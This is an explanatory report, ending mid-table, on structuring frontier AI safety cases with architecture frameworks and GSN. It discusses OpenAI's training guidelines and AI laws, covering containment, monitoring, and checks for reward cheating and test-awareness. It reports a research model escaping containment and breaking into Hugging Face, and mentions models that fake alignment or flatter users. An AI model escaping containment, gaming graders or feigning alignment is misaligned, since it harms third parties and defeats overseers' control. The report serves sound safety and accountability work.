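# Enterprise architecture frameworks as a structure for frontier AI safety cases and accountability

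## What are architecture frameworks and safety cases?

An architecture framework is a standard set of rules for describing an organisation or a large system. The rules cover which descriptions to produce, what each should contain, and how they connect. Armed forces, government departments and large companies use frameworks to keep track of their systems, processes, data and staff roles. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can use a system safely for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and defence, aerospace and the makers of self-driving cars adopted them later.

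Safety cases are now being adopted in artificial intelligence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety policies. Both companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety case for such a model needs a record of which evidence supports each claim, which version of the model the claim is about, and who is accountable for it. Large organisations have kept similar records about themselves for decades, following rules set out in architecture frameworks.

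### Why organisations wanted a common description

In 1987 John Zachman, a marketing specialist at IBM, published a short framework for describing information systems. He complained that planners, programmers and communications specialists all used the word "architecture" to mean different things. His solution drew on the building trade, where the owner and builder of a new house get different drawings because they need to know different things, not because one set is a rough draft of the other. Zachman arranged the descriptions of an information system in a grid, with a row for each kind of reader (such as owner, designer and builder) and a column for each kind of question. He began with columns for what, how and where, and those for who, when and why followed in 1992. Today's grid has six rows and six columns. It only classifies descriptions, so users must decide for themselves how to fill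 the thirty-six cells and in what order.

The US Department of Defense had the same problem on a larger scale. Its services, commands and agencies were each developing their own architectures, and in 1996 DoD set out "a common unifying approach" for all of them. It did so because forces that fight together need systems that can exchange information. The Defense Science Board and others had concluded that department-wide guidance on architecture was a key way to get such systems at a reasonable cost. In the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, Congress also made each federal agency's chief information officer responsible for an integrated architecture of the agency's information technology.

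Two families of framework originated at the Pentagon in these years. The older one began around 1986 with TAFIM, the Technical Architecture Framework for Information Management, which grew into an eight-volume manual on technical infrastructure. The Department of Defense let The Open Group, an industry consortium, build on it, and the first version of TOGAF (The Open Group Architecture Framework) appeared in 1995. The Department cancelled TAFIM in 1999. Critics said that it took a lot of time and money, and that an architecture was nearly obsolete by the time it was finished. TOGAF continued, and from 2002 it expanded beyond technology to cover business processes, data and applications.

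The other family started with the C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) Architecture Framework. Version 1.0 came out in June 1996, and *C4ISR Architecture Framework Version 2.0* (1997) expanded it. Its successor was the DoD Architecture Framework Working Group's *DoD Architecture Framework Version 1.0* (2004), or DoDAF, which covered business operations as well as warfighting. DoDAF 1.0 had three linked parts: an operational view of what needs doing and who does it, a systems view of the equipment that supports this work, and a technical view of the standards the equipment must meet. The working group also shifted the emphasis from finished diagrams to the data behind them, with a shared data model and a repository for the results.

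Later versions took that shift further. Under *The DoDAF Architecture Framework Version 2.02* (2010), which the Department of Defense presents as its official and current framework, an architecture conforms if its data follow DoDAF's data model and other users can import them through its exchange specification. Neither condition concerns how the diagrams look. This part of the history is more useful for safety cases, because people can search linked data in ways they can't search a binder of drawings.

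Britain and NATO wrote their own defence frameworks, MODAF and NAF. In 2009 the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software standards, adopted a single modelling profile for DoDAF and MODAF, and in 2017 it adopted the successor, the Unified Architecture Framework (UAF). UAF's core concepts come from the American and British data models, Canada's security views and the NATO framework, according to a background note in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards. Britain withdrew MODAF in 2021 in favour of NAF, and the March 2026 version of NAF accepts UAF's data model, so the defence frameworks have largely converged. The Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation, describes UAF as a successor to DoDAF that automatically generates DoDAF-compliant views. It is less certain whether these frameworks suit companies outside defence. OMG states in *Unified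 Architecture Framework® (UAF®)* that 90 per cent of military concepts apply equally to commercial firms, but it publishes UAF and has an interest in a high figure.

### One building, several views

These frameworks take their shared vocabulary from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, whose current edition is *Software, systems and enterprise* (2022).

A *stakeholder* is any person, role or organisation with an interest, right, share or claim in the thing being described. The residents, the electrician and the fire inspector are all stakeholders in the block. ISO/IEC/IEEE also count people whose interests conflict with the thing's success, such as a burglar, because a designer may need to plan for them. A *concern* is whatever matters to a stakeholder. The fire inspector's concern is whether everyone can get out, and the electrician's is which circuit feeds which piece of equipment.

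A *viewpoint* is a set of conventions for making and reading a description that addresses some concern. The inspector's viewpoint might require one sheet per floor, with every exit marked and the distance from each front door to the stairs written in metres. A *view* is the description produced by applying those conventions to one building, here the escape plan of this block. Applying the same viewpoint to every block in the city would produce a separate view for each.

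Suppose the street door has an electric lock. The escape plan shows the door as an exit, and the wiring plan shows it as a device on circuit four. Both plans are correct, but someone who reads only one will miss that a fire that cuts circuit four might also lock the exit. An *architecture model* solves this problem by recording each door, lock, circuit and staff role once, together with its relations to the others. Software or a draughtsman then produces the plans as views of the model. Because the model has a single entry for the street door, anyone can trace the exit to its lock and the lock to its circuit.

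ISO/IEC/IEEE call a recorded relation of this sort a "correspondence", and their examples include dependency, traceability and obligation. A correspondence that people can follow in both directions, such as from a requirement to the test that checks it and back, is a *trace link*. The 2011 edition of 42010 used "architecture model" for a portion of a view, and the 2022 edition renamed that portion a "view component", partly because some portions are plain text or tables. In common usage, "architecture model" means the store behind the views, which is the sense that matters for a safety case.

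### Where safety cases come from

In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in the north-west of England, caught fire. The accident led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* in Nuclear Engineering International. Feakins and colleagues say the safety case was formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965. Britain still licenses nuclear sites under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. According to ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, a site's operator must now produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety (licence condition 23), and must have arrangements for producing safety cases and reviewing them periodically (conditions 14 and 15).

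Other industries also adopted safety cases after accidents. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how energy, petrochemicals and transport had relied on specific rules for product design. A plant that followed the rules counted as safe. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave a company little reason to examine the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The case may include evidence that the developer followed good practice, but the developer must also explain why those practices make this system safe enough.

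The most widely used definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's ASEMS safety manual, repeats the wording of Defence Standard 00-056, which defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The safety case must amount to a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated application in a stated environment. A safety case for a lorry on British roads therefore doesn't cover the same lorry in a desert.

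The Ministry distinguishes the safety case from the safety case *report*, which summarises the argument and evidence at one moment, usually before a decision such as a trial or entry into service. The case itself starts when the project is still a concept and continues while the equipment is in use. Feakins and colleagues extend it to decommissioning. Engineers call a safety case *through-life* because it covers this whole period. Its evidence may include test results, analyses, historical records and expert judgement. The Ministry does not require all the evidence to be kept in one place, only that people can recognise the important items and trace them. It wants written cases partly because staff turnover is high and large organisations retain knowledge poorly.

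It is harder to establish how well safety cases work than how widely they are used. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are effective, though practitioners mostly believe in them. They also cite critics who think a safety case can give false assurance, because a sound one is very difficult to write and nearly as difficult to review. Serious accidents are rare, which makes it hard to test safety cases fairly.

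### An argument in five boxes

A safety case has three parts. A *claim* is something the author asserts. *Evidence* is the test result, analysis or record that the case rests on. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Early safety cases were written in prose, but gaps are hard to spot in long prose, so engineers looked for a way to draw them as diagrams.

The most common way to draw a safety case is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s in a project with Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register and others. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, York's account of the work for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the industrial partners wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. To make this possible, the York team combined the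 philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments with a software engineering method that breaks large goals into smaller ones. By 2014, according to figures Feakins and colleagues cite, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

The rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). In GSN a claim is a "goal", a reasoning step is a "strategy" and a reference to an item of evidence is a "solution". Back in the block of flats, a very small safety case might have these five boxes:

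- **Goal 1:** Everyone in the block can reach the street before smoke fills the stairs.
- **Context 1:** The block as built, with forty residents and a fire that starts in a single flat.
- **Strategy 1:** Compare the time residents need with the time the stairs stay clear.
- **Goal 2:** The slowest resident reaches the street within five minutes.
- **Solution 1:** The timed record of the evacuation drill in March.

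GSN connects these elements with two kinds of arrow. "Supported by" arrows run from Goal 1 to the strategy, from the strategy to Goal 2, and from Goal 2 to the drill record. An "in context of" arrow runs from Goal 1 to the context box, which limits the claim so that it does not cover a fire that starts in two flats at once. Arrows may never form a loop, because a loop would let a claim support itself. The only other elements in the core notation are boxes for assumptions and justifications.

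The argument fails because its strategy is to compare two times, but it gives only one. None of the five boxes addresses how long the stairs stay clear, so the case needs a third goal, supported by a smoke test or a calculation. In GSN, a hollow diamond at the foot of a box marks a claim that the author has yet to support. A reviewer could also question the other branch by asking whether the drill took place at night, with people asleep, and whether the power was on, so that the street door opened. The notation doesn't settle these questions, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says plainly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The benefit is that a reviewer can find the weak spot in a minute.

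### Two graphs with different links

Apart from their drawing conventions, an architecture model and a GSN argument have the same form. Each is a graph, a set of items joined by links, and the items and links come in fixed types. DoDAF's data model has types for the entities that make up an architecture and for the relations between them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021) does the same for arguments. Its items include claims and references to artefacts, and its links include assertions of evidence and of context. Software that can store one graph could plausibly store the other, along with links between the two. The drill record would then be a single item, linked in the architecture model to the building, the date and the person who ran the drill, and in the argument to the claim it supports. If the owner replaced the street door, a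 query would find every claim that depends on the old one.

The links in an architecture model differ in meaning from those in a safety case, though. An architecture model describes what exists or what someone plans to build. A link such as "The street door has a lock on circuit four" is a matter of fact that an electrician can check. A safety case argues that the thing is safe, and its links can be judgements. Two competent inspectors with the same papers might disagree over whether "the March drill shows that the slowest resident gets out in five minutes". An architecture model of the block could therefore be flawless even if no inspector should accept the safety case. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard is deliberately limited to description. It does not explicitly address whether a description is complete or correct, beyond noting that consistency checks can catch some errors. It now uses the term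 "architecture *description* framework" to distinguish these from frameworks for evaluating architectures, which have their own standard.

Unlike a block of flats, a frontier developer's system changes with each new training run, and its evidence dates quickly. Some of its models' behaviour was not designed by anyone, so no description of the parts includes it. Architecture frameworks were developed for equipment and offices whose makers knew roughly what they had built. It is an open question whether a frontier developer could still use one to structure its safety case, so that every claim is linked to current evidence about the right model and to a person accountable for the claim.

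## What must a frontier AI developer be able to show, and to whom?

A frontier developer has to justify its safety claims to several groups. Its executives decide whether a training run continues, and a board committee may oversee them. Regulators in Europe and several American states expect documents. The public knows a model mainly from what the company publishes, and if it causes harm, injured people and their lawyers will want to know who is at fault. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability. Since then, OpenAI and several legislatures have specified which documents they expect a developer to keep.

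### What OpenAI wants on file before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any such run on a frontier model. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. OpenAI is already applying its guidelines and expects to revise them, according to 卜's Chinese report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

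The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. For alignment training, the developer explains how it looked for flaws in the material the model learns from. Automated tools and human reviewers check the datasets, staff adjust the graders, and AI agents look for tasks on which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For containment, the developer describes the barriers around the model and testers' continuing attempts to break through them. For monitoring, it describes how it detects known kinds of misbehaviour and how quickly staff must respond to a priority alert. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

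Most of this evidence soon goes out of date. A dataset review covers only the dataset as it stood that day, and a break-in test covers only one configuration of the barriers. OpenAI allows for this by requiring the developer to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs if someone finds a new security hole or any other problem that might invalidate the safety case. The developer can do that quickly only if it already knows which runs depend on which claims.

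OpenAI also wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of the interactions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) so that investigators can reconstruct events afterwards. The rule applies to reinforcement learning, evaluation and use inside the company. An ordinary log would be weak evidence about an agent that can access the computer where the log is stored. Even tamper-proof storage, however, preserves only what the logging software captured. 卜 reports that employees can ask for the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output during an investigation. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the safety case is valid.

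The most demanding requirement concerns misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to be able to easily identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as data generation and grading. Suppose a developer discovers in October that a model it trained in June is misaligned. By then, the model may have written practice problems for a second model and graded the answers of a third. Withdrawing the first model would not fix the other two, but a developer that could identify these uses could then remove the effects of the bad output.

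To comply, a developer has to record each use of one model to train another when it happens. A finished model contains no list of the graders that shaped it, so the history would be very difficult to recover later. The record also has to cover several generations of models, since the second may already be writing practice problems for a fourth.

After a serious incident, the developer runs experiments to find the root cause, such as removing one part of the training to see whether the misbehaviour still develops. OpenAI wants the developer to publish the findings and the changes it made, and to notify affected third parties as soon as possible. The guidelines also cover who reviews a safety case, who writes the dissent and who can veto a run.

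### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the path from training to public release. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its containment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

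The safety argument changes at each stage, even when the model stays the same. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff then begin to use the model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Containment now offers less protection, so the argument has to rest more on the model's alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Public release brings many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. At this stage OpenAI runs further evaluations, publishes the results in a "system card" and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

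A reviewer therefore can't carry a claim from one stage to the next without checking what it rested on. "The model cannot reach the internet" may be true and well supported at the research stage but plainly false once staff start using the model. Some evidence carries over. Before a release, OpenAI re-examines the monitoring alerts from staff use for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed. It also replays records from Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how a model tends to behave before it leaves containment. Both depend on knowing which model produced each record.

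OpenAI answers to several bodies inside and outside the company for these decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check them, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the Attorneys General also secured commitments from the company on this kind of decision. The report's examples include how to test an unreleased model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume training after an incident.

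The public gets a narrower account. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses unexpected behaviour. It appeared on 16 September with six reports on the previous six months. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can change them. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

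### Other developers and the law

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies also include safety cases, tie their safeguards to capability levels, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare these with the Safety Integrity Levels of older industries, which specify how much a safeguard has to reduce a risk. An industry standard usually defines the integrity levels, whereas AI companies define their own levels, so outsiders can't assume that similar labels mean the same thing at different companies.

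*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what developers' policies had in common in March 2025. The policies called for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if safeguards proved insufficient. They were vaguer about outside oversight, which they expressed an intention to explore. OpenAI's September guidelines are more specific about the individual records. OpenAI has since proposed that leading developers all show adequate safeguards at agreed capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The proposal does not settle where the first threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass it.

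The law already requires some of this documentation. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". In the version METR (2025) describes, a developer compares the measured risk with predefined tiers, assesses its safeguards, and adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are. The developer proceeds only if the remaining risk is acceptable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also requires developers to publish a framework.

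OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), serves both purposes. OpenAI still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond the law. The governance framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses. For each model in scope, OpenAI writes a report on the risks and safeguards, and documents why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. This documentation comes close to a safety case because it states a claim, gives the reasons for it and names the circumstances in which someone should reconsider it.

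In Europe, OpenAI must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities or a serious incident has occurred. For its most capable models, the company also decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. It assesses the whole framework at least once every 12 months and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

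The governance framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The September guidelines therefore cover much that these legal documents mostly leave out, including training runs that may never lead to a product.

American states have added reporting deadlines. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue over $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no earlier state law did, according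 to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Records that are already linked make it easier to meet a 72-hour deadline or complete an annual audit, although neither requires a company to organise its records in a particular way. Three days is little time to establish which model was running, which safeguard failed and what the company had claimed about that safeguard. An auditor will probably want to trace a published claim back to the original test.

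### Two ways to build the argument

A developer also has to explain why its records show that the risk is acceptable. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, proposes a large argument made of linked modules. The paper observes that most work on frontier safety cases examines a model in isolation for dangerous capabilities. Older work on AI safety cases starts from a system with a known job in a known place, such as a self-driving car. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument combines the two approaches and is drawn in Goal Structuring Notation.

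The top-level argument is an ethical one about who benefits from the system, who bears the remaining risk and whether that distribution is fair. It depends on one or more arguments about complete systems, including the people who operate and oversee them. Each system argument depends on arguments about the AI models inside the system. Models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models have different types of module, which the author can link when the specialised model builds on the general one.

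A satellite that detects wildfires shows how the links work. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control this hazard, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, raise the alarm within three hours of the start, and identify 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures. False alarms are also a hazard because they send crews to the wrong place, so the system may not produce more than the existing alert service's average of 52 a month. These figures become requirements for the neural network on board. If a new version of the network found only 90 per cent of fires, an engineer could follow the link upwards and see that the claim about missed fires was no longer supported.

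Frontier models rarely come with figures like these, because nobody has fixed in advance what people will use them for. Habli and colleagues put evaluations, independent audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour in the general-purpose module, and they describe the available argument templates as preliminary. Their structure is still useful for separating claims that developers tend to combine. For example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon depends partly on what the model knows, partly on the software around it, and partly on whether hostile people can get the necessary materials. If claims about each of these are in separate modules, a reviewer can see which the developer could affect by retraining the model and which depend on someone else.

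The other approach is to standardise the parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) begins by explaining why traditional safety cases fit AI badly. Aircraft engineers specify a system before they build it and can list most of the ways it might fail, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. AI developers also often have no agreed right answers to test against, and a company that builds on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice.

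Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sort the contents of a safety case into three types of claim, five of argument and seven of evidence. A single item may belong to several types. The types of evidence include test results, expert opinion, formal proofs and data from actual use. They want a common vocabulary partly because one team's "robustness claim" can differ a lot from another's. A *template* sets out how to arrange a whole safety case, while a *pattern* is a reusable piece of reasoning for one recurring problem.

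They offer four patterns: for capabilities discovered during testing, for systems with no reliable right answers, for models that keep changing, and for decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders. An office with no agreed list of correct decisions could still argue that the AI does no worse than its current assessors. This argument is weaker than a measurement against known answers, since the current assessors may not be very good, but a reviewer can examine it.

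Lee and colleagues also propose software to keep the case current. A "Builder" would update the safety case after each round of design or testing and preserve the links between risks, controls and results. A "Validator" would let a government body or accredited third party check that the case is complete and the evidence is authentic. A "Registry" would store approved versions so that overseers could compare systems and trace changes.

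A frontier developer could use the two approaches together, with the York structure to decide how its claims depend on each other and the Australian templates to write each part in a form that outsiders recognise. Both assume that the developer can keep the links between the parts accurate as the model changes. Neither describes the developer's own organisation in detail, including its training runs, teams and approvals.

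### Arguing from tests at release

Feakins and colleagues, who include Ibrahim Habli of the BIG argument, think most research on frontier safety cases starts too late. In their March 2026 paper, they say the typical case justifies a finished model by showing that testers could not find dangerous behaviour in it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Manufacturers do test how an engine copes with birds, but a test flight without a crash would not be enough to justify the engine's safety.

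The equivalent decisions for an AI model begin well before release. A developer can change the training data so that the model learns less about chemical or biological weapons. Before building a new type of model, its managers can consider whether better performance would mean reasoning that humans can't follow. The developer continues to make decisions after release until the model is retired. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to record what the developer decided at each point and why.

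Feakins and colleagues also want the safety case to start from hazards. In older industries, engineers identify what could cause harm, remove the hazard or reduce its risk, and then document whatever risk remains. A *hazard log* records each hazard and the action taken against it, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They give the example of a model that has learned dangerous weapons knowledge from its training data. The dataset is too large for the developer to remove all such material. Training on human feedback makes the model less likely to share the knowledge but doesn't fully prevent it, so the developer adds another safeguard. Someone must then accept the remaining risk, along with any side effects of the safeguards, such as a model that flatters its users.

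Their sample safety case applies this to two hazards: weapons knowledge and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it covers what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research, so the example shows what a through-life argument looks like but does not test whether a real company could complete one.

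The criticism is partly about emphasis, since Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss through-life steps and that another influential framework mentions decisions about whether to continue training. Their stronger point is about how researchers justify the method. Papers on frontier AI recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully, but AI developers can't appeal to that experience if they keep the name and drop the methods. Even then, the experience is only modest support, because there is little evidence that safety cases work.

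On paper, OpenAI has moved well beyond a single test at release, and its guidelines address much of the criticism. They require documentation during training, covering the choice of data and graders as well as the resulting model's behaviour. A safety case can lapse when circumstances change, and the November post adds reviews at two later points.

There are still gaps at both ends of a model's life. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text, so the guidelines begin after some of the decisions that Feakins and colleagues care most about. The three stages in the November post end with public deployment and leave out retirement. In between, OpenAI organises its requirements by type of safeguard, and a developer could describe its containment and monitoring thoroughly without saying which hazard each measure reduces. Feakins and colleagues also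 object to splitting a safety case into a separate document for each stage, because early choices affect later risks. OpenAI's re-examination of alerts from staff use connects two of its stages, but a through-life case would need many more such connections.

### The links a developer must maintain

These guidelines, laws and methods come from different sources, but to satisfy any of them a developer would have to record much the same relations between its claims, models, safeguards and staff, and update that record whenever a claim, model, safeguard or staff member changes.

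| Link | What someone can find out by following it |
|---|---|
| Claim to evidence | Which tests or analyses support a claim, and which claims lose support if a test proves faulty |
| Evidence to model version | Whether a result came from the model now in use or an earlier one, and which safeguards were active |
| Safeguard to hazard | Which danger a safeguard reduces, how much risk remains, and which hazards have no safeguard |
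| Decision to person | Who allowed a training run or release, and which version of the safety case they had read |
| Model to downstream use | Which other models learned from its output or its grades |
| Claim to conditions | At which stage the claim holds, and what event would require someone to reconsider it |

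## Which architecture views would describe an AI developer's work?

Each of these links starts or ends at something a developer already has, such as a data set, a saved model or a member of staff. Before anyone can store the links, the developer needs an agreed way to describe those things. UAF helps by providing a modelling language with set types of item and link, TOGAF by providing a method for planning changes to an organisation, and Zachman's grid by classifying descriptions.

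### The UAF grid

UAF arranges its views in a grid, where each row covers one part of an organisation's work and each column covers one way of describing it. *UAF 1.2*, documentation from the modelling software company No Magic, lists ten rows and twelve columns. OMG's *Unified Architecture Framework Modeling Language (UAFML) Version 1.2* (2022) defines each view in the grid by its readers, their concerns and its contents.

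OpenAI's rule that a training run must pause if nobody acknowledges an alert would touch nearly every row:

- Strategic: the company's ability to keep training runs under control, and its plans for improving that ability.
- Operational: what has to happen, whatever the equipment. Somebody notices the misbehaviour and tells somebody else, who stops the run.
- Services: what one team provides to another, such as an alert service with a promised delivery time.
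- Personnel: the post of on-call engineer, the skills it requires and the manager it reports to.
- Resources: the monitoring software, the computers and the connections between them.
- Security: the risk, the controls against it and the protected zones where the equipment sits.
- Projects: the training runs as pieces of work with dates and milestones.
- Standards: the outside rules that apply, such as the European Code of Practice.
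- Actual Resources: the engineer on duty this week and the particular cluster, as opposed to the post and the type of cluster.
- Architecture Management: information about the description itself, including its version and who approved it.

The split between the operational and resources rows is especially useful for safety. UAF's "Implements" link connects a function of a piece of equipment to the activity it carries out. If engineers replace the monitoring software, the activity "stop the run" stays in the model, so they can check whether any function of the new software implements it.

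The columns are easiest to understand within a single row. For the monitoring system in the resources row, the structure view shows its parts and the connectivity view shows what they send each other. The processes view covers each function with its inputs and outputs. The states view shows the states a run can be in (active, waiting for an acknowledgement or paused) and the events that move it between them. A sequences view shows the order of messages in one scenario, such as an overnight alert. Parameters are measured quantities like response time, and constraints are the limits on them. The roadmap shows how the system changes over time, and traceability connects the system to the operational activities. The other columns cover motivation (needs and requirements), taxonomy (types of thing) and information (data).

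Not every cell contains a view. Martin and Alvarez (2023), in *Using the Unified Architecture Framework in Support of Mission Engineering Activities*, count 82 view specifications in the grid. MEGA, another software maker, says in its *HOPEX UAF features summary* that the grid has evident gaps because its purpose is to capture what the older frameworks contained. For example, the security row has no roadmap, so a developer whose safeguards change between research and release would have to record those changes in the resources row.

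UAF's terminology can also confuse newcomers, because it calls an entire row a "viewpoint", whereas the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard uses that word for the conventions behind one kind of view. Plum calls this clearly wrong in *Incorrect Use of MODAF::Viewpoint in Grid*, an open complaint to OMG. An earlier complaint, OMG's *'View Specification' Is Not Defined* (2022), objects that UAF's "view specification" seems to mean what the standard calls a viewpoint. OMG postponed that complaint because it had limited the work on version 1.3 to mission engineering, the planning of military missions and the systems they need. Version 1.3 came out in April 2026, according to OMG's *UAF — Unified Architecture Framework*. Because the revision was narrow, the 1.2 definitions probably still hold for most of the grid.

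UAF extends SysML, a diagram language that engineers use to model individual systems. Hause and Kihlstrom (2021) argue that modelling an enterprise also requires an architecture framework, which shows how multiple systems work together and change over time. Martin and Alvarez describe a usual hand-over point, above which engineers use UAF and below which they use mainly SysML. For an AI developer, that point might lie between the whole training programme and the internals of the monitoring software.

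Architects don't have to produce all 82 kinds of view. Martin and Alvarez warn of "model creep" and advise architects to frame the problem first so they can choose the views they need. OMG's guide to UAF suggests an order of work, from drivers and strategy through to actual resources, but lets users choose their methods and tools.

### TOGAF's development cycle

TOGAF gives much more guidance on how to do the work. Its Architecture Development Method has a preliminary phase followed by a cycle of eight phases with the letters A to H. Suppose a developer wants to be able to find every model that learned from a misaligned one. At present the name of the model that graded a run may appear only in a researcher's script. The company could go through the cycle like this:

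- Preliminary: Managers decide who will do the architecture work, and agree on principles and tools.
- A, Architecture Vision: The team sets the scope, say all reinforcement learning runs, and gets a sponsor's approval.
- B, Business Architecture: The team describes how researchers choose and approve graders today, how they should do it in future, and the gaps between the two.
- C, Information Systems Architectures: It makes the same comparison for data and software. In future, a shared register would hold the name and version of every grader.
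- D, Technology Architecture: It does the same for the servers, storage and networks that the register needs.
- E, Opportunities and Solutions: It groups the gaps into projects. One might build the register, and another might change the training software so that no run starts without an entry.
- F, Migration Planning: Managers put the projects in order after weighing costs, benefits and dependencies.
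- G, Implementation Governance: Architects check that each project delivers what the architecture requires.
- H, Architecture Change Management: Staff watch for developments, such as a new training method, and decide whether they justify another cycle.

Requirements management continues throughout, so a new legal duty can affect the work in any phase.

The cycle suits a company that needs to change how several teams work. Its main benefit here would be phase B, which requires the team to find out what researchers actually do before anyone buys software. TOGAF would help the developer build the register, but it doesn't specify which entries a safety case needs. Its data model mainly covers business processes, data, applications and technology, so a developer would probably have to add types for checkpoints and evaluations.

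Comparing the present and future states also requires someone to describe the future state. A team can do that for a register, but it can't describe in advance everything a new model will be able to do.

### Zachman's six questions

Zachman's columns work well as a checklist. For a single training run, a reviewer could ask:

- What did the model learn from, and what did the run produce?
- How did the team train and test the model?
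- Where did the run take place, and which networks could the model reach from there?
- Who approved the run, and who was responsible for watching it?
- When did each stage begin, and which tests came before which approvals?
- Why did the company consider the risk acceptable?

The rows separate these answers by the level of detail that different readers need. For the "where" question, an executive may only need to know that the run had no internet access, while a security engineer needs the list of network connections that supports this claim. If the company has only the executive's answer on file, the engineer's empty cell is a warning that the claim may be unsupported.

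Zachman's grid provides places for descriptions but no data format for the links between them, and a safety case depends on those links. Even in a full grid, a reviewer might find the test results in one cell and the approval in another, with no record of whether the approver had read those results. A developer could use the six questions to look for missing documents, then store the items and links in UAF.

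### A frontier developer in UAF

OMG did not write UAF with AI training in mind, so matching its views to a frontier developer takes some interpretation. Going by OMG's definitions, the match would look roughly like this:

| What the developer has | UAF view that would hold it | Safety question | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | Resources Information | What did this model learn from? | Partial: the view covers how the data are organised, but their origin may end up in a text comment |
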